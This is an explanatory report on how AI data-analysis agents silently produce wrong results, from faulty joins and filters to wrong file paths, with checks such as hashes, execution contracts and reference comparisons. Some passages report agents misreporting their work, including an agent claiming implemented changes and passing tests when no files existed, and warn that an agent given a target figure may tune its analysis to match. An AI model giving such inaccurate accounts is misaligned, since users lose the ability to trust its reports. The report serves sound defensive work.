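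The agents made the errors much less often when they could ask one question, which another language model answered truthfully. The last two columns of the table show how often each model asked when it was told to ask only if the task couldn't be solved without an answer.

| Model | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, one question allowed | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
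| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 51% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 67% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 33% | 4% |

The two Gemini models asked questions at nearly all the right times. That result didn't carry over to a separate set of 61 tasks, in which the request left out how the predictions would be scored. Under the same cautious instruction, Gemini 3 Flash asked about only 16% or so of the ambiguous tasks, and both GPT models asked about none. Under a looser instruction that just allowed one question, most models asked about nearly every task, including the clear ones, and many of their questions concerned style or information already in the request.

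These rates show that an agent's failure to ask a question is poor evidence that the request was clear. The blood-pressure analyst should therefore state whether "change" means a difference or a percentage, and ask the agent to list its assumptions with the table. The rates don't measure how often agents misread ordinary requests, because real tables seldom have such uninformative column names.

### Responding to an announced error

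The analyst should first find the cause, which may not be in the last error message. Wu describes a failure that began when a backup model provider ran out of free quota. The provider's response gave that reason, but each layer of software passed on less of it, until only an error code and a short phrase remained. An agent that sees only the phrase has to guess what to repair. Before accepting any change to the code in the blood-pressure run, the analyst should look at the 15 readings that Python could not convert.

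The next step is to compare the code before and after the repair, which would reveal the option that turns unreadable entries into missing values. The analyst should also test the new code on the kind of value that caused the error, because a bad repair may still handle ordinary values correctly.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how much such a test helps. They studied repairs to code affected by updates to Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript) and the database SQLite. The repairs combined code fragments from a fixed menu, so the researchers could test every possible repair. A check with typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input chosen to exercise the documented change cut this to 6.5%, and the check still rejected 1.0% of correct repairs. For updates that had caused a visible error, the share of wrong repairs accepted fell from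 29.7% to 5.3%.

The extra input was less effective at catching errors in whole programs written by GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model in the study. That model made few mistakes, but among its wrong programs that ran cleanly, the share accepted fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. So a repair that passes such a test may still be wrong.

If nobody can check the repair, it may be better to give no answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) compares automatic repair with withholding the answer whenever a check on a count fails. The comparison used 216 counting tasks with fault types the method's designers had not planned for.

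| Response to a failed check | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Repair automatically | 79 | 102 | 35 |
| Withhold the answer | 41 | 53 | 122 |

Automatic repair gave 38 more correct answers than withholding, but also 49 more wrong ones, which it marked as verified. For one type of fault, it increased wrong answers from 20 to 34 out of 36. Withholding loses many correct answers, but the analyst knows which results are missing.

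After accepting a repair, the analyst should rerun every later step, because tables and variables from before the repair may still be in use. Failed repairs can also alter data in memory, and in the runs that Tan and colleagues studied, nothing reversed those changes before the next attempt. The median run with GPT-5.6-Terra had between four and seven crashes, depending on the agent software, so these changes can build up. For the blood-pressure table, the safest course is to start a new session, run the whole script from the two original files and confirm that 380 patients have a usable change.

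## Wrong output: analyses that run cleanly and give the wrong answer

Rerunning the analysis from the original files removes leftovers from earlier attempts, but it repeats any mistake in the code. A mistake that produces wrong output doesn't crash the run, so the repair loop never starts.

Most faulty database queries seem to run cleanly and return the wrong answer. *Reward Blindness* (2026) reports results for four systems that turn questions into SQL, all built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and tested on the 1,534 questions in the BIRD benchmark. Between 84% and 99% of each system's incorrect queries had semantic errors, meaning that the query did not answer the question asked. The share was lowest for the weakest system, which got 39% of the questions right, and highest for the strongest, which got 68%, so the mistakes that better systems still make are harder to notice.

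### How a query goes wrong

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to rank its regions by what the average active customer brought in during the previous quarter. Trial accounts don't count, and the agent has to name the top region. An agent could report total revenue, leave the trial accounts in, group by sales office, use the wrong kind of quarter, or match customers to revenue by name.

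Suppose the North has 10 eligible customers who brought in €1,000, or €100 each, and the South has 20 who brought in €1,600, or €80 each. The right answer is the North, which has the higher revenue per customer. In the following table, which uses invented figures, each row after the first contains one error that puts the South ahead.

| Form | What the query does | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
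| Correct | Divides total revenue by the number of customers | €100 | €80 |
| Source | Uses orders placed instead of revenue; the South's orders come to €2,400 | €100 | €120 |
| Filter | Leaves in five northern trial accounts that have no revenue | €67 | €80 |
| Join | Matches on name; two southern customers with €300 each share a name, so each gets the revenue of both | €100 | €110 |
| Grouping | Groups by sales office; the southern office serves two northern customers with €400 each | €25 | €109 |
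| Unit | Reads the southern amounts as euros, although they are in cents | €100 | €8,000 |
| Denominator | Divides by invoices, of which the North has 25 and the South 20 | €40 | €80 |
| Statistical definition | Takes the median customer; most bring in €25 in the North and €56 in the South | €25 | €56 |

The source error counts as wrong output, not wrong location, because the agent chose orders deliberately.

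Of the wrong figures, only the €8,000 looks odd. Someone who didn't know the business would have no reason to question the others.

One query can contain several of these errors. In an example from *SQLens* (2025), a query used the wrong filter and also joined clients to accounts by comparing a client number with an account number. It returned 0 when the correct count was 26. Fixing only the filter would have changed the result to 23, which is arguably more dangerous because an analyst is less likely to question 23 than 0.

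*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) examines 174 queries that ran on an Oracle database but returned the wrong result. It estimates that about 60–70% grouped or aggregated at the wrong level, 15–20% had a faulty join, and 15–20% had a missing or reversed filter. These are rough estimates from one system, but they suggest that grouping deserves at least as much attention as filters.

People who write reference queries for benchmarks make the same mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about enrolment in grades 1 to 12 whose reference query used the K-12 figures, which include kindergarten. Another reference query swapped latitude and longitude, so it looked for weather data in northwestern Ukraine instead of the Persian Gulf.

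### Auditing the computation as well as the answer

A wrong query can also give the right answer. If the North had two trial accounts instead of five, leaving them in would reduce its average to €83, still more than the South's €80. The agent would correctly name the North, but the same query might give the wrong answer next quarter.

Dutta and Moharir propose catching such cases by auditing the recorded computation, or trace. A trace has integrity if it meets seven conditions. The computation must be explicit and runnable, and it must use tables and columns that exist. The operations must match the request, and running them again on the same data must give the same result. The reported answer must follow from that result, and a reviewer must be able to inspect the whole record.

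Their main tool is an execution contract, a short list of what the agent intends to compute, written before or alongside the query. For the blood-pressure request it might read:

```
population: patients who did not withdraw
join:       changes to patients, on patient_id, one row each
measure:    visit 3 minus visit 1, in mmHg
group by:   treatment arm
result:     mean change
```

A program can compare the contract with the query, and a person can compare it with the request. Dutta and Moharir recommend that the agent normally write the contract before seeing any data values, so that it can't adjust the plan to fit a result, but they did not test this.

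They did test the contract itself, on 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model wrote a query directly, wrote a summary in words first, or wrote a contract first. A program then compared the operations in each query with those in a reference query. The measure of interest is the share of correct answers that come from an invalid trace, which they call the CAIT rate (Correct Answer / Invalid Trace):

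CAIT = N(correct answer and invalid trace) / N(correct answer)

| Prompt | Queries that ran | Correct answers | Traces that passed | Correct answer, invalid trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query only | 84 | 20 | 39 | 11 of 20 (55.0%) |
| Summary, then query | 83 | 22 | 43 | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |
| Contract, then query | 82 | 24 | 40 | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |

The results do not show that contracts help. With so few correct answers, the 95% interval for the contract condition runs from 25.6% to 67.2% and overlaps heavily with the other two.

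These results also don't show that half of all correct answers are lucky, because the program compares the structure of two queries and can reject one that is written differently but does the same thing. The reference queries are also unreliable. Jin and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev.

Across the three prompts in the table, 31 of the 122 queries that passed the audit gave a correct answer (25%), compared with 35 of the 127 that ran but failed it (28%), so passing this audit was no evidence that the answer was right. Writing the computation down still gives a person something to check, but this automatic comparison is too crude to replace a human check.

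### The duplicate-patient join

The blood-pressure run from the start of the report shows how a join produces wrong output. Suppose the agent has already computed one change per patient and stored the results in a table called changes. It then runs this query:

```sql
SELECT p.arm, AVG(c.change) AS mean_change
FROM changes c
JOIN patients p ON c.patient_id = p.patient_id
WHERE p.withdrawn <> 'Y'
GROUP BY p.arm;
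```

A join pairs each row in one table with every matching row in the other. If patient i has aᵢ rows in the first table and bᵢ in the second, the joined table has Σ aᵢbᵢ rows. Of the 380 patients who should be in the analysis, 372 appear once in each table and eight appear twice in patients.csv. The joined table therefore has 372 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 388 rows.

The size of the error depends on which patients are duplicated. Suppose one arm has 190 patients with a mean change of −10.0 mmHg, and the eight duplicated patients are all in that arm and have a mean change of −22 mmHg. The query returns (190 × −10 + 8 × −22) / 198, or about −10.5 instead of −10.0, an error a reader wouldn't spot by looking at the table.

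A uniqueness check does expose it:

```sql
SELECT patient_id, COUNT(*)
FROM patients
GROUP BY patient_id
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

A search for repeated patients should return nothing, but it returns eight. In pandas, adding `validate="one_to_one"` to the merge stops the script with an exception if either table repeats a patient. The analyst only needs to know that each patient should appear once, and can use the check without a reference answer.

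Counting distinct patient numbers corrects the reported total to 380 patients, but the average still uses 388 rows. Deleting the repeated rows works if the two entries for each patient agree. If they put a patient in different arms, someone has to find out which is right.

Joining two tables with different levels of detail can also count values more than once. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) gives an example in which one table has sales by customer, date and channel, and another has sales by customer, date and product. Suppose a customer uses two channels and buys three products on the same day. Joining the tables on customer and date produces 2 × 3 = 6 rows, so the customer's revenue from the first table counts three times and the units sold from the second count twice. A small test may miss this, because with one channel and one product the join produces a single correct row.

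Karayannidis has a method for catching such joins before anything runs. The designer declares what one row of each table represents, and an algorithm derives what one row of the result will represent. This would catch the sales join but miss the duplicate patients. The designer would declare "one row per patient" for patients.csv, and the join is sound if that is true, so someone would have to look at the data to find out that it isn't.

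### Checks in order of cost

Range and unit checks take the least work, at about one line of code per column. Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) is normally around 120 mmHg, or 16 kPa, so a rule that readings must lie between 60 and 260 will catch any recorded in kilopascals. The rule has to apply to the readings themselves, because the changes between visits may look normal. If a clinic recorded both visits in kilopascals, a fall of 10 mmHg would appear as a fall of 1.3, which is believable for a single patient.

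Range checks also find codes that stand for missing values. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes agents trying to reproduce a published study whose household income variable used 999,996 for "no answer". If one respondent in 100 has that code and the others average 30,000, including the code raises the mean to about 39,700. But the swapped coordinates would pass a range check, because 26.75 and 51.5 could each be a valid latitude or longitude.

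A failed check should stop the run. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* found that agents often used a bad value despite a warning, and 70.1% of their answers were wrong. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. When the software withheld the value, 1.7% of answers were wrong.

Counting rows before and after each join takes almost as little effort. In the blood-pressure run, the counts go from 1,200 visits to 400 changes, then to 408 rows after the join and 388 after the exclusion. The increase from 400 to 408 shows that the join is the faulty step, which a final count alone would not show. Counting distinct patients also helps, because a join that loses eight patients and duplicates eight others leaves the number of rows unchanged.

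Reconciliation means comparing a total with a figure from elsewhere, such as the enrolment log or a published report. It takes longer because someone has to find a figure that covers the same people and period. A mismatch also gives little indication of its cause. Karayannidis points out that a mismatch with a source system may be discovered months later, many steps after the join that caused it.

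A mismatch with the published result may not mean that the analysis is wrong. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to reproduce 2,190 claims from 20 published cancer studies. It reproduced 77.4% of them, came close for 3.5% and failed for the other 420. Of those failures, 251 came from data problems, usually that the original data were no longer available. Only 48 of the 420 (11.4%) were the agent's mistakes, including 13 cases where it selected the wrong patients and six where it used the wrong denominator or standardisation.

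Liu and colleagues counted a number as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. That tolerance is reasonable for old registry data, but it would miss the duplicate patients, because 388 is only 2.1% more than 380 and the faulty mean is just under 5% from the correct one. Patient counts should match exactly. Keeping the published figure out of the prompt is also sensible, because an agent given the target may adjust the analysis until the result matches.

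Some reconciliation requires only the numbers in the report itself. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) presents PROVE, a system that checks whether numbers are consistent within and across clinical-trial tables. If a cell reports n patients out of N, for example, PROVE recalculates the percentage as 100n/N. Other rules check whether categories add up to their total and whether related tables use the same denominator.

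Lu and colleagues tested PROVE on ten synthetic trial reports with 15 seeded errors each. It found every error when the tables used the expected labels. With reworded labels, its detection rate fell to 47%, about what biostatisticians achieved in a review of 15 minutes to an hour. Adding a language model to interpret the labels raised the rate to 99%, while ordinary code still did the arithmetic. PROVE has rules for every kind of error that was seeded, so real reports would probably be harder. If every table in a report came from the same 388 rows, the tables would all agree with one another.

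In perhaps ten minutes, an analyst can calculate the changes for a few patients by hand from the readings in visits.csv and compare them with the agent's results. If the agent subtracted visit 3 from visit 1, the analyst will see a mismatch at the first patient whose pressure changed. Errors that affect only a few patients are much harder to find this way. A random sample of five out of 380 has about a 10% chance of including one of the eight duplicated patients, so it's better to choose some cases because they look unusual.

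Known-effect checks change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. The analyst could add 10 mmHg to every visit 3 reading in a copy of the data, which should raise the mean change in each arm by exactly 10. If it falls by 10 instead, the agent has subtracted the visits in the wrong order. If it rises by about 7, the agent has probably calculated a percentage.

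That test won't reveal the duplicates, because the mean over 388 rows also rises by 10. A better test is to enter another patient twice in the copy of patients.csv. The result should stay the same, but with the agent's join it will almost certainly change. The analyst therefore has to suspect a particular kind of error before choosing what to alter, much as with behavioural checks on simulation models.

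These checks can raise false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that in language tasks, about 60% of the 937 violations that people reviewed were real errors. False alarms should be rarer in data analysis, where arithmetic determines the expected effect. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes MRSQLGen, a related method for SQL that rewords the question and compares the results of the two queries. This is closer to checking whether repeated runs agree.

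The most demanding check is comparison with a reference implementation, a trusted program that does the same calculation. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a program to predict the afterglow of the Big Bang, a calculation in which a small error in an early step can silently shift everything after it. The agent compared its results with those of CLASS, an established program, to track down discrepancies. After a few days the two programs agreed to within 1%. An analyst with a trusted script from an earlier trial could do the same, comparing the individual changes first, then the joined table, then the means.

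### Errors that only a numerical comparison found

The clearest evidence for using reference implementations comes from lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates how quarks behave on a grid of points in space and time. *LQCDMASTER* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested LQCDMaster, an agent that writes programs for these calculations. Using GPT-5.4, the agent wrote programs for 70 tasks, and all 70 had valid syntax and completed a test run.

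Gao and colleagues then compared each program's output with that of a program written by an expert. In 63 tasks the numbers matched to within about 10⁻¹². Three results differed only by an overall sign, as if the visits had been subtracted in the wrong order. The other four were wrong, although their programs had passed the automated code checks and the test run. All four were among the 15 tasks on baryon three-point functions, which took the experts longest to program.

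A second run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the experts in 56 tasks, with three sign differences and 11 failures. This time the failures were mostly in other kinds of task, and many came from assigning the wrong type of quark. Some were only differences in output format. Such a comparison therefore needs an agreed format, or it will raise false alarms like those in Necula's first experiment.

The drawback is the time it takes to write the reference. The experts needed between one and eight hours to write a program for each kind of task, while LQCDMaster took between 3.5 and 11 minutes. Writing a reference for every analysis would use up all the time the agent saved. Checking against a reference makes more sense when a trusted program already exists, or when the new code will run many times. Asking the agent for a second version is faster, but the agent may misread the request in the same way.

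### RADAR: checking each operation against the data

Most of these checks depend on someone remembering to run them. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that runs some of them automatically while an agent works.

RADAR first profiles each file, listing its columns and sample values and recording whether it inspected the whole file or only part. A language model uses these profiles to choose the files that seem relevant to the question. The agent then works through eight typed operations, which are commands with fixed fields. For example, Scan loads a table, Probe lists the values in a column, and Query runs SQL. For each query, the agent must name the input tables and the output table.

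After every operation, RADAR records the agent's request and details of the result, such as column names and row counts. It checks the next query against these records before running it. If they conflict, RADAR rejects the query and gives the agent the reason. It skips a check when it lacks the records that the check needs. An empty result can be correct, so when a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR sends the agent information about the values involved and lets it decide what to do.

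The rule for filters shows why it matters how much of the data RADAR has seen. Suppose a query asks for rows where country is "United States", and a preview of the table shows only "USA" and "Canada". The filter may be wrong, or "United States" may appear further down. RADAR can reject the filter only if it has a complete list of the column's values:

Complete(T, c) ⇔ 0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

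Here d is the number of distinct values in column c of table T, ignoring missing ones, L is the list that Probe returned, and τ is the largest number of values that Probe will list in full. The formula requires that d is at least 1 and at most τ, and that L has d entries with no repeats. If the column has two distinct values and L contains "USA" and "Canada", the list is complete, so RADAR rejects "United States" and shows the agent the two values it could use.

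The same rule would catch the filter that looked for "yes" in a column of "Y", but not a filter for "USA" in a column that also contains "United States", because "USA" does appear in the column and the filter misses only some of the rows.

RADAR has a similar rule for joins. In one task, an agent without RADAR had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without a matching condition and got a table of all 25 combinations. RADAR rejected the same kind of join before it ran, and the agent matched the entries by rank instead. In another task, a join silently dropped one year of data. RADAR's record of the agent's inspection showed which year was missing, which helped the agent repair the join.

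### What the RADAR audit found

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, the agent whose 580 zero-scored runs included 405 silent errors. Both used the same model on the same 1,054 tasks.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered tasks | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Transformation errors, share of delivered tasks | 12.4% | 3.7% |
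| Scope or selection errors, share of delivered tasks | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Transformation errors are mistakes in reshaping or combining data, such as the 25-row join. Scope and selection errors involve using the wrong data or the wrong part of it. The number of tasks with transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, while the number with scope and selection errors fell only from about 171 to 161.

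The two systems differ in many ways, so the checks don't account for the whole improvement. When Yan and colleagues switched off RADAR's checks, feedback and automatic repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. They rose to 409 when the agent started with only basic file information instead of the evidence RADAR normally collects. Showing an agent more of the data before it begins seems to matter at least as much as checking its queries, which fits Necula's finding that a metadata card removed most wrong filters.

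The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it leaves out partly correct answers. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of error is large and has a plausible explanation. A program can detect a missing join condition without understanding the question, because the omission conflicts with the data. A query for the wrong group of patients may not conflict with anything. For example, if the analyst meant to group patients by the treatment assigned, a query that groups them by the treatment taken would still name a real column and run without errors, but it would answer a different question.

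*Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) similarly distinguishes errors that can be spotted from the structure of the database alone, such as averaging a column of text, from errors that can be spotted only by someone who also knows the question. A program can't detect the second kind by gathering more information about the tables.

Liu and colleagues give an example where the choice of definition changes the conclusion. A published study of bone cancer used the registry's own category for bones and joints, and found no significant improvement in mortality in the 2000s or 2010s compared with the 1990s. An agent replaced that category with a range of tumour-site codes, which added 3,974 records and made the improvements in both decades significant. Both versions used real codes and ran without error. A reviewer needed medical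 expertise, the database and its manuals to conclude that the agent's definition was probably less defensible.

Omitted data are just as hard to check automatically. RADAR can inspect the tables named in a query, but it has little basis for flagging the omission of a file that the agent never considered relevant. To catch these errors, the analyst has to compare the agent's choices with the request. In the blood-pressure analysis, the analyst would have the agent state which patients, readings and definition of "arm" it used, then check each against the trial protocol.

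## Wrong location: the right work in the wrong place

An agent can choose the right patients, readings and definition of "arm" and still leave the analyst with the wrong table. Suppose the analyst finds the eight duplicate patients and asks for a corrected version. The agent moves into the project's scripts folder, fixes the join and runs the script. The script opens the data files by their full paths but saves its output to the relative path results/table2.csv, so the new table ends up in scripts/results/table2.csv. The analyst opens results/table2.csv at the top of the project and sees the old table. One arm still shows a mean change of about −10.5 mmHg instead of −10.0, and the analyst can't tell from the number that it is out of date.

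A writing error caused the stale table. In a reading error, the agent reads from the wrong place, such as last month's version of visits.csv, the wrong sheet of a workbook or a column with a similar name. It then saves the result where the analyst expects it.

Reading errors leave no misplaced file, so the evidence is usually in the trace. Writing errors leave evidence on the disk, but the intended file keeps its old contents, and the agent may have overwritten something else. A writing error can also cause a reading error later. If the analyst then asks for a chart of results/table2.csv, the chart will show the old means.

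### How the location goes wrong

A relative path such as results/table2.csv starts from the current working directory, so it refers to a different location when the agent changes directory. An absolute path, such as /home/ana/trial/results/table2.csv, starts from the top of the file system and always refers to the same location. In the example, the scripts folder contains no results folder, so Python would normally stop with an exception. However, many scripts create any missing folder before saving, which prevents the exception and removes the only warning that the location is wrong.

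Duplicate file names cause similar trouble. An agent that searches the project for visits.csv and opens the first match may get the copy in an archive folder. A whole project can also have several copies, because Git, the version-control system, lets a user keep multiple working folders (worktrees) for it. An agent can edit one while the user looks at another.

An editor holds another copy of any file it has open. Martin Monperrus's post on the lost-update problem describes a failure this can cause in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. If the editor autosaves a new, still empty file before the agent has finished writing it, the agent finds that the file already exists and doesn't write the rest.

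Positional references go wrong when rows or columns move. Suppose a spreadsheet lists patients, and those in rows 5 and 9 have withdrawn. The agent deletes row 5, and every row below it moves up by one. It then deletes row 9, which now holds the patient from row 10. One withdrawn patient stays in and one eligible patient is gone, but the count still matches the enrolment log, so comparing the two won't expose the error. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), which trains models to edit spreadsheets, lists such shifts among the weaknesses of editing through general-purpose code. Models also often confuse clearing cells with deleting rows or columns, and a deletion moves everything after it.

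### A change of directory that failed

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, traced how errors develop in command-line coding agents. They collected 3,843 runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks whose tests inspect only the final state of the system. To compare all the models across three kinds of agent software, they analyzed only 89 tasks and 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels.

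They marked up to three time points in each failed run. The table's last column gives the steps for one run, in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository.

| Time point | Meaning | Median step | Website run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive error | The error that determined the failure | 7 | 2 |
| Point of no return | The step after which the agent never got back on course | About 12 | 6 |
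| First visible sign | The first observable evidence of the error | About 16 | 23 |

At step 2 of the website run, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent took the lack of output as success, although it was still in a folder called /app. At step 6 it tried to create a branch, again saw no output, and decided to build the site there. It wrote every page without an error. At step 23 it tried to stage the files for saving in Git and got an error that the folder was not a repository.

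The way the command was written may explain why no error appeared. It searched for a folder named .git and passed the parent folder's name to `cd`, which changes directory. If the search finds nothing, that name comes out as a single dot, meaning the current folder, so `cd` succeeds but leaves the agent where it was. Printing the current folder would have shown /app, which helps only if the agent has the repository's expected location to compare it with. `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` is a better test because it should either print the repository's top folder or fail.

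The agent could still have recovered during the gap between the first two time points. In the website run, this gap lasted four steps, and the error then stayed hidden for another 17. The median gap across all failed runs was only one step. (The medians in the table differ by five steps, but the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.) In 39.1% of the failed runs, there was no gap.

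Zhao and colleagues make clear that "no return" means only that the agent did not recover. At step 22 it could still have moved the website into the repository. A misplaced table is just as easy to move once someone knows about it, so the delay before the first visible sign matters more to an analyst than the point of "no return".

The most common cause of a decisive error in the study was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified. False premises accounted for 30.7% of failures, but the category covers much more than location, and the study does not count wrong-folder errors separately.

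In another false-premise case, the agent had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It saw the message "sudo: not found", which means that a program for running commands as administrator is missing, and wrongly concluded that it lacked permission. The message came from the second of two linked commands, which ran only because the first had succeeded in creating /srv/shared. The agent then built another shared folder under its home folder and checked the access settings there, finding them all in place on the wrong folder.

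Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could catch failures as they happened. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, cut off at different points, and had it judge whether each run had passed the point of no return. The model caught 18.2% of the runs that had passed it when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For false premises, the share rose from 15% to 32%. The improvement makes sense for location errors, because recognising the wrong folder requires knowing the right one.

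These were software tasks, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. The median steps may be different for current agents or for a short data analysis.

### Edits to the wrong cells

Wrong-cell edits are harder to count than misplaced files because a list of changed files shows that a workbook changed, but not which cells. Spreadsheet benchmarks measure related problems. *SheetAlign* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model that edited workbooks by writing Python programs. The programs ran on 97.1% of the workbooks but produced the right result on 29.2%, so on roughly two workbooks in three the program ran but produced a wrong result.

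Before writing code, the model had to state which cells it would change and which it would read, and the software then showed it those parts of the workbook. When the researchers removed this step, accuracy fell to 21.4%, while 96.7% of the programs still ran. On a second set of business tasks, accuracy fell only from 24.9% to 23.3%. The step also supplies headers and formulas, so its benefit can't all come from helping the model choose the right cells. Larger systems do much better on the first benchmark, where Gemini in Google Sheets scores 70.5%.

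The same researchers trained the model with two scores that would suit a direct measurement of wrong-cell edits:

precision = required edits made correctly / all edits made

recall = required edits made correctly / all required edits

If an agent has to fill 20 cells and fills the column beside them instead, recall and precision are both zero. If it fills the right 20 and five others, recall is 1 and precision is 0.8. The first error is a wrong location and the second is scope creep, but a single accuracy score would count both as failures.

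Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, checked whether agents changed parts of Office files that should have stayed the same. On 50 hard tasks, each involving a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document, they compared those parts of the spreadsheet with the original. The spreadsheet failed this check in 33 of 46 deliveries by WorkBuddy, 44 of 50 by Doubao and 35 of 49 by OpenAI's Codex, or 77% overall. No person has reviewed these automatic results, and a failure could mean one trivial change.

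An agent can edit the right place and still make unwanted changes elsewhere. On 50 easier tasks, Codex made every requested edit correctly, but a hidden sheet became visible in eight workbooks. *WordInferBench* (2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on Word documents where it had to infer the right edit from the rest of the document. It left everything else intact in 89.6% of tasks. None of these studies reports how often an edit intended for one cell ended up in another.

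### Reading back through the same tool

Agents often check an edit by reopening the file, but this gives false reassurance about the stale table. The agent opens results/table2.csv from the scripts folder and gets the new file, so it sees the corrected means and reports them truthfully. The analyst opens the same relative path from the top of the project and sees the old means.

Reading a file back can fail to reveal a missing edit even when the path is right. Aident AI's *Claude Code Says Edit Succeeded but Git Diff Is Empty?* describes a bug report on GitHub, Claude Code issue 85700, in which the Edit tool reported success and the Read tool showed the new text, but five other programs, including grep, Git and Python, read the original file. The user was working in a worktree and had set up a hook, a program that runs before each edit. The account is second-hand, comes from a company that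 sells tools for agents, and does not establish the cause, so it is weak evidence that the bug exists as described.

The reasoning behind the warning applies even without the bug. A check is informative only if it is less likely to pass when something is wrong. If two tools share a cached copy of a file, an edit made with the first will appear in the second whether or not it reached the disk.

*Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes a similar case. The user accepted changes to several files, and the agent reported that it had implemented them and that the tests passed. Checks from outside the tool found none of the new files on the disk. The agent later said it had treated a shadow copy of the file system as the real one, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The error was a wrong location if the files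 existed in such a copy, and silent non-execution if they existed nowhere. Checking the disk from outside the session catches either error.

### Finding the corrected table

The simplest precaution is to have the agent state the absolute path of the output before it starts, and have the script print the path it actually used:

```python
from pathlib import Path

out = Path("results/table2.csv")
# ... save the table to out ...
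print("Wrote", out.resolve())
```

In the example, the agent announces /home/ana/trial/results/table2.csv and the script prints /home/ana/trial/scripts/results/table2.csv. The script should print the path it actually used because the agent may simply repeat the one it intended. An absolute path in the script would have prevented the error, provided the path was right and nobody later copied the project to another folder.

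A list of expected files catches more. Before the run, the analyst writes down which files should change, here the script and results/table2.csv. Hashes show which files did. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the contents will almost certainly change it. On Linux, these commands compare the whole project before and after:

```
find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2 > ../before.txt
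# the agent does its work
find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2 > ../after.txt
diff ../before.txt ../after.txt
```

The comparison lists a changed script and a new file, scripts/results/table2.csv. It does not list results/table2.csv, which the analyst expected to see. The combination suggests what kind of error to look for:

| | Expected file changed | Expected file did not change |
| --- | --- | --- |
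| No unexpected changes | No sign of a problem | Probably silent non-execution |
| Unexpected changes | Possibly scope creep | Probably wrong location |

Temporary files will cause some false alarms. The commands also cover only the project folder, so a table saved in the home folder would look like silent non-execution. Git can produce a similar list, but Aident AI points out that `git diff` leaves out new files that Git isn't tracking. `git status` shows them unless Git is set to ignore them, as it is for data and results in many projects. The file names are enough to find misplaced files, and reading the line-by-line diff is a check for scope creep.

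Modification times are quicker to check. If the corrected run began at 11:40 and results/table2.csv dates from 09:14, the file can't be its output. A recent time is weaker evidence, because copying or resaving a file can update the time without changing its contents. Comparing hashes shows whether the contents changed. The hash can stay the same after a successful correction if the change was too small to affect the rounded figures, but here the mean should have moved from −10.5 to −10.0.

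The analyst should run these checks in a separate terminal or file browser rather than ask the agent to run them. If the agent works in a container or on a remote machine, the analyst has to look where the finished files are supposed to arrive.

### Names and hashes for reading errors

Comparing files before and after the run does not reveal whether the script read the wrong file, because reading a file does not change it. A hash can identify an outdated input. The analyst records the hash of the final visits.csv when the trial's data manager releases it, and the script stops if the file it opens has a different hash. This works even if someone has given an old version the current name.

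The best precaution is to refer to sheets and columns by name. By default, the Python library pandas reads the first sheet in a workbook, so if a colleague inserts a sheet of notes at the front, the script will read the notes. If the script specifies the sheet called "Visits", it reads that sheet wherever it is, or stops with an exception if it doesn't exist. Similarly, deleting withdrawn patients by patient number rather than row number avoids errors when rows shift. *Spreadsheet-RL* gives its agents a tool that finds headers and other text in a sheet, so they can locate a column by its label before editing it.

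Selecting a column by name can still return the wrong one. If a table has two columns called bp, pandas keeps the first as bp and renames the second bp.1, so code that selects bp gets the first whether or not it is the right one. A check for duplicate names can catch this only if it reads the header row of the original file, because the names are all different once pandas has renamed them.

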